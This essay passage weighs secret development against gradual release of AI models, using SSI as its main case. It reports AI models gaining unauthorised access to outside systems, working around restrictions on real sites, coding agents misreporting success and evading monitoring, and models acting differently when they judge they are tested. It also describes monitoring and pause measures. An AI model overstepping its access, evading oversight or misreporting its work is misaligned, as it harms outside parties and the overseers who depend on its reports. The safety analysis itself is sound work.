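His remarks have not led to a release. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November, found that SSI had published no model, product or research paper in 29 months. In August, an SSI investor said a first model was days away, but none appeared. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year at 5%.

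### Harm before release

The case for holding a model back assumes that the model does little harm in the laboratory. That assumption was reasonable when models only produced text for researchers to read. It is weaker for agents, because developers test them by letting them act, sometimes on real systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on released models. Such tests normally omit these safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do, but this means an unreleased model can be more dangerous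 per task than the version customers get.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models stuck to the exercise, never hid what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the models' false belief that they were in a simulation does not fully excuse them, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked.

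These incidents were rare and hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a developer running 10,000 tests would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing none. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until at least August, after coming across overlooked transcripts while preparing records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

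Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases from October's review. During tests and staff use, Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers did not intend, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

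OpenAI had similar trouble with a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use the model, which then failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, improved the tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company announced a two-week pause in some training in August, explaining that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

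OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The following week it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

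The table lists the main measures the two companies took. Its sources are Fortune (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report.

| Company | Measure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity |
| OpenAI | Staff pause the training run or evaluation if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm |
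| Anthropic | Software searched the records of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for escapes and configuration mistakes |
| Anthropic | Software blocks attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic | Internal evaluations have no live internet access until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring |

At OpenAI, staff may take up to an hour to pause a run after the software detects worrying activity, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Blocking an action before it happens avoids this delay, provided the software recognises the action as dangerous. Anthropic searched its records and found no model that had broken out of its isolated test environment. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these had compromised an outside system.

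Secrecy still helps, because a model with a few hundred users has fewer opportunities to do harm than one with millions. The reported harm was also small. But whether a model has been released is a poor measure of its risk. An unreleased agent with internet access can harm people outside the company, as Uber's test car did in Tempe. SSI has reported no incidents, but it publishes almost nothing, so the absence of reports is not evidence about how it tests its models.

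### Does gradual release teach the right things?

OpenAI wrote that its July experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. That experience showed that ordinary use can reveal what tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so it is better evidence for giving people access to a model in stages than for selling it to the public.

Small-scale use can miss rare failures, though. If SSI's staff of about 50 each gave a model 20 tasks a day for 250 working days, they would complete 250,000 tasks in a year and have a 22% chance of encountering a failure that happens once in a million tasks. A product handling 100 million tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times a day.

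SSI could run many more tasks in simulation, but a model may behave differently there than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

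That gap is reassuring in one sense, since the models behaved better in real use, but another model could behave worse in real use than in testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Anthropic did not report whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse. The company writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

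A large release is therefore a good way to find rare failures that are survivable and within current models' abilities. It helps much less with failures that require an ability no released model has, such as hiding a plan from every monitor for months. A billion harmless conversations with a model that can't do this would be almost no evidence about one that can. Finding an irreversible failure in public use would also be too late. OpenAI's best reply is that smaller versions of the problem will probably appear first, as they did in July. That is likely if progress is smooth, but it is an assumption about future models that past releases have not established.

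### The race

Gradual release can also speed up competition. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, about two months later. Each release shows rivals what is possible and brings in customers and investors who pay for the next model. A developer may then have less time to study each model before it has to ship the next, which undermines the learning that was supposed to justify gradual release.

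SSI avoids some of this by staying quiet, but a company that advances capabilities as fast as possible is still in the race. If it succeeded in secret, rivals and governments would also have to guess the size of its lead, and might rush because they feared it was large.

Visible progress can also make companies more careful. Sutskever predicted in the same interview that competitors would start to cooperate on safety once AI felt powerful. Ten months later, Siddiqui reported that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. By then the companies had disclosed several incidents, and a developer that discloses nothing cannot warn others in this way.

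### What outsiders can do before a release

Outsiders can study a released system without the developer's help. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by merging code without permission. Each behaviour appeared in perhaps 170 sessions, enough to show developers and customers what to look for. Outsiders cannot study SSI's unreleased models this way.

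A release also gives a government a chance to intervene. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for some weeks in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity. If a company released only one final product, officials would have to make their most important decision about the company without the practice that earlier releases provide.

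SSI could answer part of this objection by giving independent testers access before any release, much as Anthropic shared records with METR. So far, the only outsiders known to have seen its research are investors. Nvidia, a chip supplier, said it had obtained "rare access" before signing its deal, but checking whether research is promising is different from auditing its safety.

SSI's defenders can also argue that society is already adapting to AI through other companies' products. This is true of general effects, such as cheating in schools or changes in office work, but less true if SSI's system works differently. Globes reported speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after training by changing its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Today's released models mostly keep the same weights until their developer updates them.

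The speculation may be wrong, but it fits what Sutskever told Patel. He imagined a superintelligence more as a very able student than as a finished expert, and expected it to learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. SSI's tests before release would then cover the system only as it was before that learning. SSI would have to monitor the system in use to find out whether it was still safe after a year of work, and correct it if it was not. OpenAI already does this with its own systems, but SSI would be doing it with a far more capable system and no experience from earlier releases.
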